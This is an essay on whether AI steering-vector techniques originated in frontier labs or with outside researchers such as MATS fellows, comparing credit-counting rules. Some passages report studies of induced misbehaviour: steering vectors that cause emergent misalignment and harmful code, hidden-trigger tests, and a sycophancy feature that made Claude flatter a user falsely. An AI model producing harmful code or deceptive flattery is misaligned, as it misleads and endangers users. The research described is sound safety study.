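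A better candidate is the work of Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan of Yale University, who computed steering vectors from a single training example in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs* (2025). They started with a vector and repeatedly adjusted it until adding it to the activations made the model produce the desired text, rather than subtracting one mean from another. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky used this method to find a vector that made a model write one piece of harmful code. The vector also made the model more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. He ran such experiments on a machine described in a comment under the post as "our lab's node", which presumably belonged to his university research group.

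Dunefsky had therefore found, apparently with university resources, that moving activations in one direction can cause emergent misalignment, but he had not found the features that explain it. Because his vector came with no interpretation, it could not show that the model was taking on something like a villain's character, and it offered no obvious way to detect the problem early. He had also written an earlier interpretability paper with Nanda, which Lu and colleagues cite. A strict search for a team with no lab link would exclude him for that reason. But the connection is much weaker than having a mentor on the project itself, and it would be unreasonable to credit Google DeepMind with everything a former co-author does later.

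*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, a forum post from 8 June 2025, is another possible outside discovery. Its authors fine-tuned a single layer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, extracted steering vectors from the fine-tuned model, and used them to misalign the original. The vectors only partly reproduced the effect, and the authors concluded that one vector at one layer was not enough to explain it. A reader would have to check the authors' affiliations, mentors and funding at the time before counting this as an outside discovery. Even if they had no lab ties, their result was weaker than OpenAI's or the fellows'.

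There is thus fairly good evidence that people outside the labs could find directions that cause emergent misalignment, and did so at about the same time. The evidence is weaker for the persona features, because every known early discovery involved lab staff or people they supervised. No outside team is known to have found an equivalent of the Assistant Axis before January 2026. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, someone would probably still have found the axis eventually, because it is prominent in popular open-weight models, but any date would be a guess.

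### Abandoned projects and informal influence

Parallel discoveries are easy to miss because researchers seldom publish projects they have given up. Arditi and Chen did, but another team that learned of OpenAI's work in the same month may have moved on without publishing a paper or post. The known parallels are therefore a minimum, and an outside group could have been close to the Assistant Axis without anyone hearing of it.

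Publication also ends the test of whether outsiders would have found the axis on their own. Once Lu and colleagues had released their paper and code, other researchers could use the axis directly, so they had no reason to rediscover it. The lack of an independent discovery after January 2026 is therefore no evidence that outsiders were incapable of one. Only the months before publication count, and there were about five between the announcement of persona vectors and the axis paper.

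Removing inputs one at a time somewhat overstates the case that the lab was unnecessary. MATS could have replaced Anthropic's money, and someone else could have supervised Lu, but all the replacements might not have been available at the same time. Without the fellowship, the mentor and the stipend, she might have worked on a different problem.

Informal influence is even harder to remove, because mentors affect research in ways that acknowledgements don't record. A mentor may talk a fellow out of a dull project, or recognize that an odd result is important. Influence also passes in both directions between labs and outsiders. Betley and colleagues, a group led from the nonprofit Truthful AI, discovered emergent misalignment, which OpenAI and the Anthropic fellows both studied. According to Wang and colleagues, the insecure code that Betley's group used to discover it came from a dataset by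 Hubinger and others, who had made it for a 2024 paper at Anthropic.

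## When a lab supplies only a mentor: MATS steering papers from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic gave the Assistant Axis project a fellowship, a supervisor and a public announcement. Google DeepMind is less involved in steering research at MATS. Some of its employees mentor MATS fellows, but the lab doesn't pay those fellows, and its name doesn't appear on their papers. Four steering papers from 2024 to 2026 were produced this way, each supervised by Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy or both. The two men worked at Google DeepMind for most of that time.

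### Choosing a vector by its effects

A steering vector's effect can be quite different from what the feature it came from suggests. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) found a feature that was active on the names of months. Adding its direction to Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, made the model write the digits of years. The feature turned out to be active only on months that followed a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

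They therefore selected vectors by measured effect. They added a vector, had the model write short texts, fed the texts back in, and recorded how much the average activation of each of 16,384 features had changed. After doing this for 50,000 vectors, they fitted a formula that predicts the changes:

predicted changes = *xM* + *b*.

Here *x* is the steering vector, *M* is a table with one column per feature, and *b* lists the changes that occur whichever vector the researchers add. To target feature *j*, they computed

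*s* = *M*ⱼ / |*M*ⱼ| − *Mb* / |*Mb*|

and scaled the result to length one. The first term is the direction that most increases the target feature, and subtracting the second reduces the side effects common to all steering. Suppose that the column for "London" is (3, 4), the column for some generic feature is (1, 0), and *b* is (0, 2). Then *Mb* is (2, 0), and *s* is (0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8). Steering along *s* still increases the London feature but slightly reduces the generic one.

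GPT-4o-mini scored the steered texts for topic and coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. Across nine topics, their method averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for a version of Contrastive Activation Addition and 0.13 for ordinary feature steering. It was best on seven topics. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, its lead over Contrastive Activation Addition was smaller, with averages of 0.34 and 0.25, and it was clearly best on only four topics. All of these scores are somewhat inflated because they use the steering strength that worked best for each method.

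The computing was cheap. Measuring that many vectors, with 896 texts of 32 tokens for each vector, means generating about 1.4 billion tokens. At an assumed 20,000 tokens a second, this would take one rented processor 20 hours and cost about $60 at $3 an hour. The sparse autoencoders would have been much harder to replace. They came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind released in 2024 and that Conmy and Nanda helped to make. Google DeepMind therefore contributed more than a mentor's time to this paper, but the autoencoders were available to anyone.

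### Steering how a model reasons

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to control habits in that reasoning, such as expressing doubt or "backtracking" (abandoning one approach for another). They collected reasoning on 500 tasks from small open-weight models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained to imitate its R1 model. GPT-4o labelled each passage by habit. For each habit, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages and the token just before each one, where the model in effect selects its next step. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset.

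This gave a candidate vector for every layer. Venhoff and colleagues chose among them using attribution patching, which uses the output's sensitivity to small changes in the activation to estimate how much adding a vector would change the model's next word. They then steered three models on 50 new tasks. Adding the vectors for backtracking, doubt and testing examples made each habit more common, and subtracting them made it rarer. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain because, as they acknowledge, GPT-4o's labels contained errors.

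The extraction method is difference in means, so the new parts were mostly the choice of target and the search for the right layer. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found features for backtracking in the full R1 model at about the same time. Someone would probably have learned to steer backtracking in 2025 without a mentor from Google DeepMind.

### Fine-tuning that works like steering

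The other two papers use steering vectors to explain what fine-tuning does. The first is about out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model acts on a conclusion that no single training example contains. For instance, a model trained on distances between "City 12345" and other places may be able to name the real city.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by attaching LoRA parameters to a single layer. They recorded the vector that these parameters added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. In nearly all of the 780 possible pairs, the two vectors lay along almost the same line, so fine-tuning had in effect installed a steering vector. When the researchers trained such a vector directly, it matched or beat LoRA on tests of risk-taking,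 mathematical functions and cities. Neither method worked on a fourth test, of whether a model could report that it had a hidden trigger, so the explanation may not cover every case.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, extended this idea to subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a "student" copy of the model comes to prefer cats too after being fine-tuned on those numbers. The researchers computed a teacher vector by subtracting the teacher's mean activation under a neutral instruction from its mean under the cat instruction, and a student vector by subtracting the student's mean activation before fine-tuning from its mean afterwards. During training, the student vector turned steadily toward the teacher vector.

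To test whether this vector caused the preference, they reset the student's activations along it to the original model's values. If *v* is the student's vector scaled to length one, *h* is the student's activation and *h*₀ is the original model's, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + (*v* · *h*₀ − *v* · *h*)*v*.

This is the activation-capping formula with *v* · *h*₀ in place of the fixed minimum, except that it applies to every activation. It removed more than half of the preference. Across 16 animals, the better the teacher's vector steered the original Qwen model, the more strongly the student tended to acquire the preference (correlation 0.752). Steering had no effect for four animals, and the student did not learn those preferences.

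The title is slightly too strong, since a good part of the preference could survive the reset. Blank and colleagues concede that the vector is not a complete explanation, and they found a much weaker effect in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen. Still, they explained something that had been puzzling since Cloud and colleagues, including Samuel Marks of Anthropic, first described subliminal learning.

### Employers missing from the title pages

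None of the mentors listed an employer on any of these papers.

| Paper | Other authors' printed affiliations | Mentors, all without a printed employer | Support acknowledged | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalnev and colleagues (2024) | None, only personal email addresses | Conmy | MATS | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
| Venhoff and colleagues (2025) | Oxford, Buenos Aires | Conmy, Nanda | None | Three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models |
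| Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) | MIT, independent | Rajamanoharan, Nanda | MATS, office space from a Cambridge-Boston charity, a US government fellowship | Gemma 3 12B |
| Blank and colleagues (2026) | Stanford | Rajamanoharan, Conmy, Nanda | MATS | Qwen 2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B |

A search for "Google DeepMind" among the affiliations would miss all four papers. A search for "MATS" in the text would probably miss the one on reasoning. Only MATS's page for that paper identifies it as the work of a fellow, Constantin Venhoff. MATS's page for the 2026 paper names no fellow. Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia may have been fellows whom MATS did not list, or they may have taken part only in the short trial before Nanda's program. Nanda has also helped people from that trial write papers.

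*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey with authors from many institutions, lists Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind. Their blank affiliations on MATS papers are therefore probably deliberate, most likely because they see themselves as mentoring in a personal capacity.

MATS's own descriptions fit that reading, though not perfectly. For summer 2026, MATS told applicants they could work with individual mentors or organizational research groups, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Nanda and Conmy, by contrast, have streams under their own names. But MATS's *Neel Nanda* page lists him as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, and a fellow choosing a mentor would reasonably see that job as part of what he offers.

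In 2025, Nanda advertised for fellows in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, where he introduced himself as the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He did not explain whether his employer gives him time for mentoring or has any say in the projects. Google DeepMind does not appear to have stated a public position either. That he mentors in a "personal capacity" is therefore only inferred from missing affiliations on title pages.

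The blanks also hide job changes. By mid-2026, MATS's page on Arthur Conmy described Google DeepMind as a previous employer, so he may already have left when the subliminal learning paper appeared that June.

None of the four papers names a provider of computing power. MATS offered fellows computing resources in its early 2025 and summer 2025 programs and presumably covered much of the cost. Google can also help a MATS project without any decision by Google DeepMind. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), another MATS paper, acknowledges the TPU Research Cloud, through which Google gives outside researchers free use of its AI chips.

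### Who chooses the project

Nanda's applicants spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their own choice and send him the results. However, he gives them a long list of problems that interest him and tells them he will be more excited about work that matches his interests, so ambitious applicants have a strong reason to pick from the list. He invites around 32 applicants to a five-week trial, which ends with a research sprint in pairs, and takes about eight of them into the 12-week program.

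Nanda describes his main role as helping fellows with "research taste", meaning skills that take years to learn but little time to use. A supervisor with good taste can spot a dead end, suggest a cleaner experiment or think of another explanation for a result. Nanda also points fellows to papers they have missed. Five of his eight fellows in one 2025 cohort had little experience of interpretability, so his judgment probably mattered a great deal. It may have mattered less for Joshua Engels, who had already published several papers in the field and whom Nanda mentions as one of his most experienced fellows.

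Conmy is more open about directing the work. He tells applicants to MATS that he enjoys "being pretty involved in projects" and finds it easier to steer them than to teach someone to work fast. He talks through project ideas with each fellow, so the idea could come from either person.

Mentors outside the frontier labs can be just as directive. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, the mentor and fellow agree on a project that suits the fellow's preferences and the center's research goals. In a stream on defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and leave the fellows "significant tactical freedom". Mentors generally influence the topic wherever they work, so that influence is poor evidence that a frontier lab shaped the project.

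### A steering paper with no lab mentor

Activation Addition, from 2023, also came out of MATS. Its mentor, Alexander Turner, listed a research center at Berkeley as his affiliation later that year. On his website, The Pond, he has tagged 12 posts with MATS, six of them about activation engineering. The earliest of the six, from March 2023, is about controlling a maze-solving program. MATS fellows were therefore working on steering, under a mentor with no known job at a frontier lab, more than a year before the first of the four later papers.

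Activation Addition resembles the 2024 paper on targeted steering in most relevant ways. Both groups tested a new kind of vector on a small open-weight model, with computing that an individual could afford. One author of the later paper worked at Google DeepMind, although the two groups look equally independent on paper. The main practical difference was that the later paper used Gemma Scope. The comparison suggests that a fellow needs an experienced mentor, but not necessarily one from a lab. One pair of papers can't show how often an equally good mentor would have been available outside a lab, and Nanda alone had supervised more than 30 MATS papers by 2025.

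### When a mentor originates a technique

A mentor can contribute a question, a method, advice on experiments or help with writing. Only contributing the method makes the mentor an originator of the technique. A mentor who asks "what does fine-tuning change?" has helped to originate the paper, but many techniques could answer that question. Similarly, a mentor's feedback can greatly improve a technique that someone else originated.

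*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of a paper whose method came from a mentor. It examines which sentences in a model's reasoning matter most. According to the contribution statement, Conmy, a mentor who worked at Google DeepMind, proposed the resampling method used to measure this. The two fellows did the research, engineering and writing, so the paper is theirs in most other respects.

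In the out-of-context reasoning paper, Engels first discovered that fine-tuning one layer was enough and that the result looked like a steering vector. He was a fellow and a doctoral student at MIT, funded by a government fellowship. Nanda was the primary supervisor and gave guidance throughout. The contribution statement also credits "SE" with regular ideas and feedback. Those initials match none of the authors and presumably mean Senthooran Rajamanoharan. Unless SE suggested the experiment that led to the discovery, the central finding came from outside the lab.

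For targeted steering, the evidence is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Slava Chalnev and Matthew Siu, the two fellows, built a tool for browsing the effects of features, which the paper credits with the insights that led to the new method. It also thanks two non-authors, Yeu-Tong Lau and Kai Fronsdal, for discussions that helped develop the method. Because the idea emerged from exploring data during the project, it is unlikely to have been Conmy's plan from the start, although he may have suggested what to look for.

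The paper on reasoning has no such clues, but one part of its method, attribution patching, has a published history. Nanda described it in 2023 and Conmy co-wrote a paper on it that year, so it probably came into the project through them or their earlier writing. The team used it to choose a layer, a useful but secondary step, and any reader of those publications could have done the same.

The idea behind the subliminal learning paper may have come from its mentors. Nanda and Rajamanoharan had supervised the out-of-context reasoning paper a year earlier and co-written the 2025 paper on a single direction for emergent misalignment. In both, fine-tuning worked largely like a steering vector. Anyone who had worked on those projects would naturally wonder whether the same was true of subliminal learning. But Blank and Bhatia could have read the earlier papers and had the idea themselves, so this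 is only a plausible guess.

### Outside work or part of a lab's agenda

The case for treating the four papers as outside work is strong. The fellows were students or independent researchers, and the support they acknowledged came from MATS, the US government and a charity. All the models they used were open-weight. Nanda meets each pair of fellows for 1.5 hours a week, or 18 hours over a program in which the pair works about 960 hours combined. Google DeepMind did not put its name on the results, and nothing suggests it could have stopped publication.

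The case for seeing these papers as part of a lab's agenda rests on the fellows' topics. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his Google DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now favours work that serves a definite safety goal and that researchers can check on today's models. His MATS stream takes the same approach and also calls it pragmatic interpretability. Several fellows a year, paid by someone else, therefore work on problems close to his team's, and the lab can use whatever they publish. It can also hire them, as it did Conmy, who was one of Nanda's MATS fellows before he joined the team.

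Google DeepMind clearly benefits from the papers, but so does anyone else who reads them, and benefiting doesn't show that the lab originated the research. The timing also makes it less certain that the fellows got their agenda from the lab. Nanda had told MATS applicants about his change of interests by August 2025, months before the talk, and the papers on reasoning and out-of-context reasoning were already public. What he learned from fellows may have shaped his team's plans as much as those plans shaped the fellows' work.

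Google DeepMind's agenda is also hard to separate from Nanda's. He presumably leads the team because of his views on interpretability, and would take them with him to a university or a nonprofit. The lab's influence would be easier to establish if a mentor had directed fellows to a problem he knew about only from unreleased models. None of the four papers shows signs of this. Their questions came from published research, and their experiments used models that anyone could download. On present evidence, they are best described as outside work supervised by lab employees, though the subliminal learning paper is the most likely to owe its central idea to the mentors.

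## How the counting rule changes the answer

The share of steering techniques that came from frontier labs depends on the rule for counting a paper as a lab's. For example, Anthropic is the only frontier lab in the author lists of Activation Addition, Contrastive Activation Addition, persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, and its share of these four ranges from 0% to 100% under different reasonable rules.

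### The tally

The table uses the latest version of each paper. Only Anthropic employees count as lab authors, except in the column that also includes Anthropic fellows.

| Paper | Any lab author | First author printed as lab staff | First author on lab staff during the work | Lab authors as printed | Lab authors, counting Anthropic fellows | Lab authors by position during the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
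| Activation Addition | Yes | No | No | 1/7 = 14.3% | 1/7 = 14.3% | 0/7 = 0% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Yes | Yes | No | 3/6 = 50% | 3/6 = 50% | 1/6 = 16.7% |
| Persona vectors | Yes | No | No | 1/5 = 20% | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Assistant Axis | Yes | No | No | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% | 3/5 = 60% |
| **All four** | **4 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **0 of 4** | **36.1%** | **51.1%** | **24.2%** |

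The percentages in the bottom row are simple averages, in which each paper has the same weight:

- as printed: (14.3 + 50 + 20 + 60) / 4 = 36.1%
- counting Anthropic fellows: (14.3 + 50 + 60 + 80) / 4 = 51.1%
- by position during the work: (0 + 16.7 + 20 + 60) / 4 = 24.2%

If fellows count as lab authors, the lab gains Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi on the persona vectors paper and Christina Lu on the Assistant Axis paper. The number of papers with a lab first author would also rise from one to three. If authors are classified by the position they held during the work, Monte MacDiarmid, Nina Panickssery and Meg Tong no longer count as lab authors, even though the latest versions of their papers list Anthropic beside their names.

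The 24.2% average is less certain than the other two because it depends on when people changed jobs. It is based on the assumption that MacDiarmid had not yet joined Anthropic and that Tong did her share of the work as a MATS fellow. If Tong was already an employee, the average is 28.3%. If both were, it is 31.9%.

These four papers illustrate the counting rules, but their averages don't describe the field, because the papers are well known and unusually hard to classify, and each one can move an average by up to 25 percentage points. Adding the four MATS papers that Google DeepMind employees supervised would halve the printed average to 18%, because the mentors listed no employer on any of them.

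### Who benefits from each rule

The any-author rule measures whether a lab took part at all. The LessWrong analysis of 477 safety papers used a version of it to decide which papers had a lab affiliation. The rule favours organizations whose staff collaborate widely or mentor outsiders, and it gives a lab the same credit for one author in seven as for three in five. Lab researchers often co-write safety papers that other organizations lead, so the rule can raise a lab's total considerably.

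A first-author rule is a better guide to who led the work. It favours universities and fellowship programs, where students and fellows usually lead, but it can also credit a lab with research that someone did before joining it. The only lab first author in the table is Panickssery, who listed MATS in the first version of her paper, so using the earliest versions reduces the lab total from one to zero.

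The last author is often the supervisor, so someone might count a paper as lab-supervised when its last author is at a frontier lab. Three of the four papers have a last author at Anthropic: MacDiarmid on Activation Addition and Jack Lindsey on two others. Three is the correct total, but the rule wrongly includes Activation Addition and misses Contrastive Activation Addition. Alexander Turner, not MacDiarmid, managed the team for Activation Addition, according to the contribution statement in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Contrastive Activation Addition had a lab mentor, Evan Hubinger, but he is fifth of six authors, and the last is Turner, who was then at a Berkeley research group.

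Classifying authors by the position they held during the work is the most informative of these rules about origin, because it doesn't credit a lab for authors it hired later. It also takes the most effort, and it fails when nobody can date a job change. Even with perfect dates, it would count a lab mentor who supplied the central idea as one author among several.

Job changes can also hide a fellowship program's role in a paper. Activation Addition listed MATS for only one of its seven authors in 2024, down from three of six the year before. Lisa Thiergart now listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Turner had become an independent researcher. In the July 2024 version of Contrastive Activation Addition, no author listed MATS, and the program appears only in the acknowledgements. MATS's share of that paper is 0% by the latest affiliations, 50% by the earliest ones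 and 67% by the list of fellows on MATS's page for it.

### Fractional counting and double affiliations

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has two basic methods for assigning credit for shared work. Full counting gives every institution on a paper one whole credit, while fractional counting divides a single credit among the authors. The Nature Index, which ranks institutions by their papers in selected journals, publishes both counts.

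Under full counting, the July 2024 version of Contrastive Activation Addition earns one credit each for Anthropic, Harvard, the University of Göttingen and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. One paper therefore produces four credits, so adding up institutions' totals would greatly overstate the amount of research. Fractional counting gives Anthropic 3/6 and the others 1/6 each, for a total of one. It is better for calculating institutions' shares of a field, while full counting is adequate for finding how many papers an institution contributed to.

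Fractional counting has its own weakness because it treats all authors as equal contributors. MacDiarmid, who wrote most of the main library code, gets 1/7 of the credit for Activation Addition. Juan Vazquez, who joined for the later version and ran experiments on newer models, gets the same share. Adding him reduced everyone else's share from 1/6 to 1/7, although they had done no less work.

One common remedy is harmonic counting, which gives more credit to earlier authors. The author in position *i* of *n* receives

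(1/*i*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*).

For the Assistant Axis, the Anthropic employees are in positions two, four and five, so the lab's share is

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 0.95 / 2.283 = 41.6%,

compared with 60% under equal division. The same formula gives 5.5% for Activation Addition, 59.2% for Contrastive Activation Addition and 8.8% for persona vectors, for an average of 28.8%. But harmonic counting suits machine learning badly because it gives the least credit to the last author. Lindsey receives under 9% of each of the two papers he supervised, which is probably too little.

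The result also depends on how the rule treats authors with several affiliations. Lu has three on the paper by Lu and colleagues. Suppose Anthropic fellows count as lab authors. If Lu counts fully toward each affiliation, Anthropic's share is 4/5, or 80%, but the institutions' shares add up to more than 100%. The Nature Index would divide her share equally among the three, which gives Anthropic (3 + 1/3) / 5, or 66.7%. Counting only her first affiliation, MATS, gives Anthropic 60%.

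Equal division assumes that Oxford, MATS and Anthropic contributed equally to her work, and nothing in the paper supports that assumption. An affiliation can mean that an institution paid the author, supervised the project or just enrolled the author as a student, and bibliometric databases rarely record which.

### Counting funders or components

A funder rule credits whoever paid for the research. Anthropic presumably paid stipends and computing costs for persona vectors and at least part of the Assistant Axis, so it gets credit for two of the four papers. Neither of the other papers names a funder. If a mentor's salary counts as funding, Anthropic's total rises to three, because it employed Hubinger, a mentor on Contrastive Activation Addition.

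This rule favours organizations with large budgets, whether or not they had any of the ideas. Applied consistently, it would credit MATS's two main philanthropic donors with much of the steering research that MATS fellows did in 2025, though few people would say that the techniques originated with those donors. The rule is still useful for the narrower purpose of finding out whether a line of research depended on a lab's money.

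A component rule instead divides each paper into its parts and credits only those that were new. Four of the six components of persona vectors came mostly from earlier outside research, and the other two, preventative steering and projection difference, were joint work by Anthropic and its fellows. If Anthropic gets half the credit for joint work and none for inherited work, its share of the paper is

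(4 × 0 + 2 × 1/2) / 6 = 1/6, or about 17%.

That is close to Lindsey's 1/5 of the author list, but only by coincidence. Leaving out the inherited components would give 50%, and combining steering and monitoring into one component would give 20%. The half credit is arbitrary, since nobody outside the team knows who proposed the two new uses. A component rule is the best protection against crediting the latest paper for older or repackaged work, but the total can change easily because there is no natural way to count a paper's components.

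### Published counts of safety research

People who survey AI companies' safety research face the same choices. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. It also had to be about safe AI development, meaning technical work to prevent large-scale misuse or accidents.

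Ignoring its dates and search method, this rule would count three of the four steering papers. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis qualify because they appear on Anthropic's website, although fellows led both. Contrastive Activation Addition qualifies because of its first author, but only in the July 2024 version. Activation Addition fails the first-author test. The rule therefore counts a co-authored paper in full or not at all, and it counts a fellow's paper if the company publicizes it.

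The IAPS researchers found 80 papers and sorted them into categories. The largest was "enhancing human feedback", which covers better ways to use human preferences in training, with 31 papers (39%). Mechanistic interpretability had 19 (24%). They found none on multi-agent safety or on controlling AI systems that a developer does not trust.

The number of papers depended on the search method. An earlier summary, IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, gave 61, but errors in the code had excluded some papers, and correcting them raised the total by 31% without any change to the rule. The count also depends on which groups are treated as part of a company. Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain, another Google research group, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023, so the same researchers doing the same sort of work could enter the count because of a reorganization.

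In a comment on Stein-Perlman's (2024) LessWrong post about the study, *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy, then at Google DeepMind, estimated that the data also missed about half of his lab's interpretability output in the period. He named three missing papers, and two more that would count if interpretability were defined as broadly as enhancing human feedback. Delaney replied that most of them had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. He declined to add them by hand because that would have treated the companies inconsistently.

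Adding all five would bring interpretability to 24 of 85 papers (28%), still second to enhancing human feedback at 31 (36%). Interpretability would need 13 added papers in total to take the lead. Under an any-author rule, the many MATS papers that Neel Nanda supervised might be enough, but only if the search did not rely on printed affiliations. The zero counts are even more sensitive to the rule, because a single co-authored paper would change a zero.

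Conmy and Delaney also discussed what counts as a paper. The IAPS dataset included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic called it a paper on its website, but left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable. Accepting each company's own label avoids judging quality, but it favours companies that call more of their output papers.

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, another commenter, took the study as "quite strong evidence" that most safety research does not come from the top labs, because the labs' total was tiny compared with everything on arXiv in the same period. His conclusion may be right, but the study alone cannot support it because it counted no outside papers. Comparing its total with all of arXiv would also mix a strict definition of safety research with a much looser one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to counting papers at all, though he thought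 outside research had probably produced more safety progress in total.

The IAPS study also warns that companies may keep some safety research private, for instance to protect a commercial advantage, so any count of papers could understate how much of this research labs do. It describes interpretability as relatively unproblematic to publish, so this is a smaller concern for steering than for defences against attackers.

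Stein-Perlman's survey, *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, started partly from the IAPS data but selected papers more narrowly, for their relevance to extreme risks. He mostly ignored collaborations with outside researchers, including MATS papers, and admitted that this was "pretty bad". A rule like that would exclude most or all of the four steering papers. He had planned to have researchers score each paper's quality, which would have addressed part of Greenblatt's objection, but gave up because he expected scorers to be hard to find.

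He also argued that researchers, not the labs that employ them, deserve most of the credit for safety papers. Labs contribute salaries and access to powerful models, but may also make researchers publish less. On that view, a large lab total mainly shows that good researchers want to work there. This is a good reason not to treat a count of papers as a measure of what the company added.

*Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger dataset of 9,439 generative AI papers, published between January 2020 and March 2025, to compare five companies ("Corporate AI") with six American universities ("Academic AI"). Some of the company papers come from the IAPS data. These categories suit a comparison of large institutions but have no obvious place for an independent MATS fellow, or for a student at Oxford, which is not among the six universities. Any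 comparison between the groups also depends on how papers with authors in both are counted. Assigning them all to the corporate group would raise its total, and counting them in both groups would make the two look more alike.

### A record instead of a single label

For individual techniques, it is better to record the idea, method, execution, supervision, money and model access separately. The idea is the question or insight that started the project, and the method is the procedure that answers it. Execution covers the experiments, code and writing. Model access is whether the work needed a model whose activations only a lab could read.

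For the first four entries, the record should give names and, unlike CRediT, each person's position at the time and the evidence for it. It should also allow "unknown" as an answer. The table below applies a short form of the record to the four papers.

| Entry | Activation Addition | Contrastive Activation Addition | Persona vectors (new uses) | Assistant Axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Outside (Turner) | Unknown: fellows or lab mentor | Unknown: fellows or lab supervisor | Unknown: fellow, early mentor or lab staff |
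| Method | Outside | Unknown: fellows or lab mentor | Unknown: fellows or lab supervisor | Axis extends persona vectors; source of capping unknown |
| Execution | Outside in 2023; one author may have joined Anthropic before the 2024 version | Mainly MATS fellows; Tong's position unclear | Led by Anthropic fellows | Fellow and lab staff |
| Supervision | Outside (Turner) | Lab (Hubinger) | Lab (Lindsey) | Lab (Lindsey; early mentorship from Cem Anil) |
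| Money | No funder named | MATS support; no funder named | Presumably Anthropic | MATS and Anthropic programs; shares unknown |
| Model access | Open-weight | Open-weight | Open-weight | Open-weight |

The record takes longer to compile than an author count, and some entries will remain blank unless authors publish fuller contribution statements. A fellowship program could collect most of this information when a project ends, while people still remember who suggested what. The fellow and the mentor should fill in the idea and method entries independently.

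Anyone who still needs a total can calculate one for a single entry. Lab staff supervised three of the four projects, and none of the four needed a model that only a lab could open. One of the four ideas came from outside a lab, and the origin of the other three is unknown. Anyone who reports 36% or 51% in a survey has decided how to count those three, and should state that decision next to the percentage.

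## What mixed origin implies for building frontier models

Knowing exactly who contributed what to a steering paper would not settle whether a safety-focused organization should build frontier models. Building them can give an organization revenue, expert staff, a research agenda and access to model internals that outsiders can't inspect. Many fellowship papers on steering drew on a lab's money, staff or agenda, but their steering experiments used open-weight models. In contrast, Anthropic's steering experiments on its own model, Claude, required inside access.

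### Feature steering on Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on middle-layer activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, each with its own direction. It approximates an activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of these directions, with fewer than 300 weights above zero per token on average.

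To steer, the researchers "clamp" a feature, which means fixing its weight at a chosen value. If the feature's direction is *d*, its current weight is *f* and the chosen value is *c*, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *f*)*d*.

Suppose a flattery feature has a weight of 1 on the current token and a highest recorded weight of 4. Clamping it to five times that maximum sets *c* to 20, so the researchers add 19 times the feature's direction. When they did this with a real feature for sycophantic praise, Claude congratulated a user on inventing the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, it pointed out that the saying was old.

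Another feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified this feature in a version of Claude that it offered on its public website for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if someone asked this version how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have run these experiments on Claude, but the technique itself may not have needed Claude. Templeton and colleagues cite three earlier projects that steered models with similar features, one of them by Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind. They also credit outside work on steering, including Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition. They mainly added scale, since researchers did not yet know whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model. An outside group with enough computing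 power might have answered a similar question on an open-weight model, some of which already had about 70 billion parameters.

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (November 2025), Louapre set out to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B and knew of no earlier public reproduction. The 18-month gap is weak evidence that outsiders couldn't have made one. Chalnev and colleagues had steered Google's Gemma with features in 2024, so most people who could have copied the demonstration probably had little reason to.

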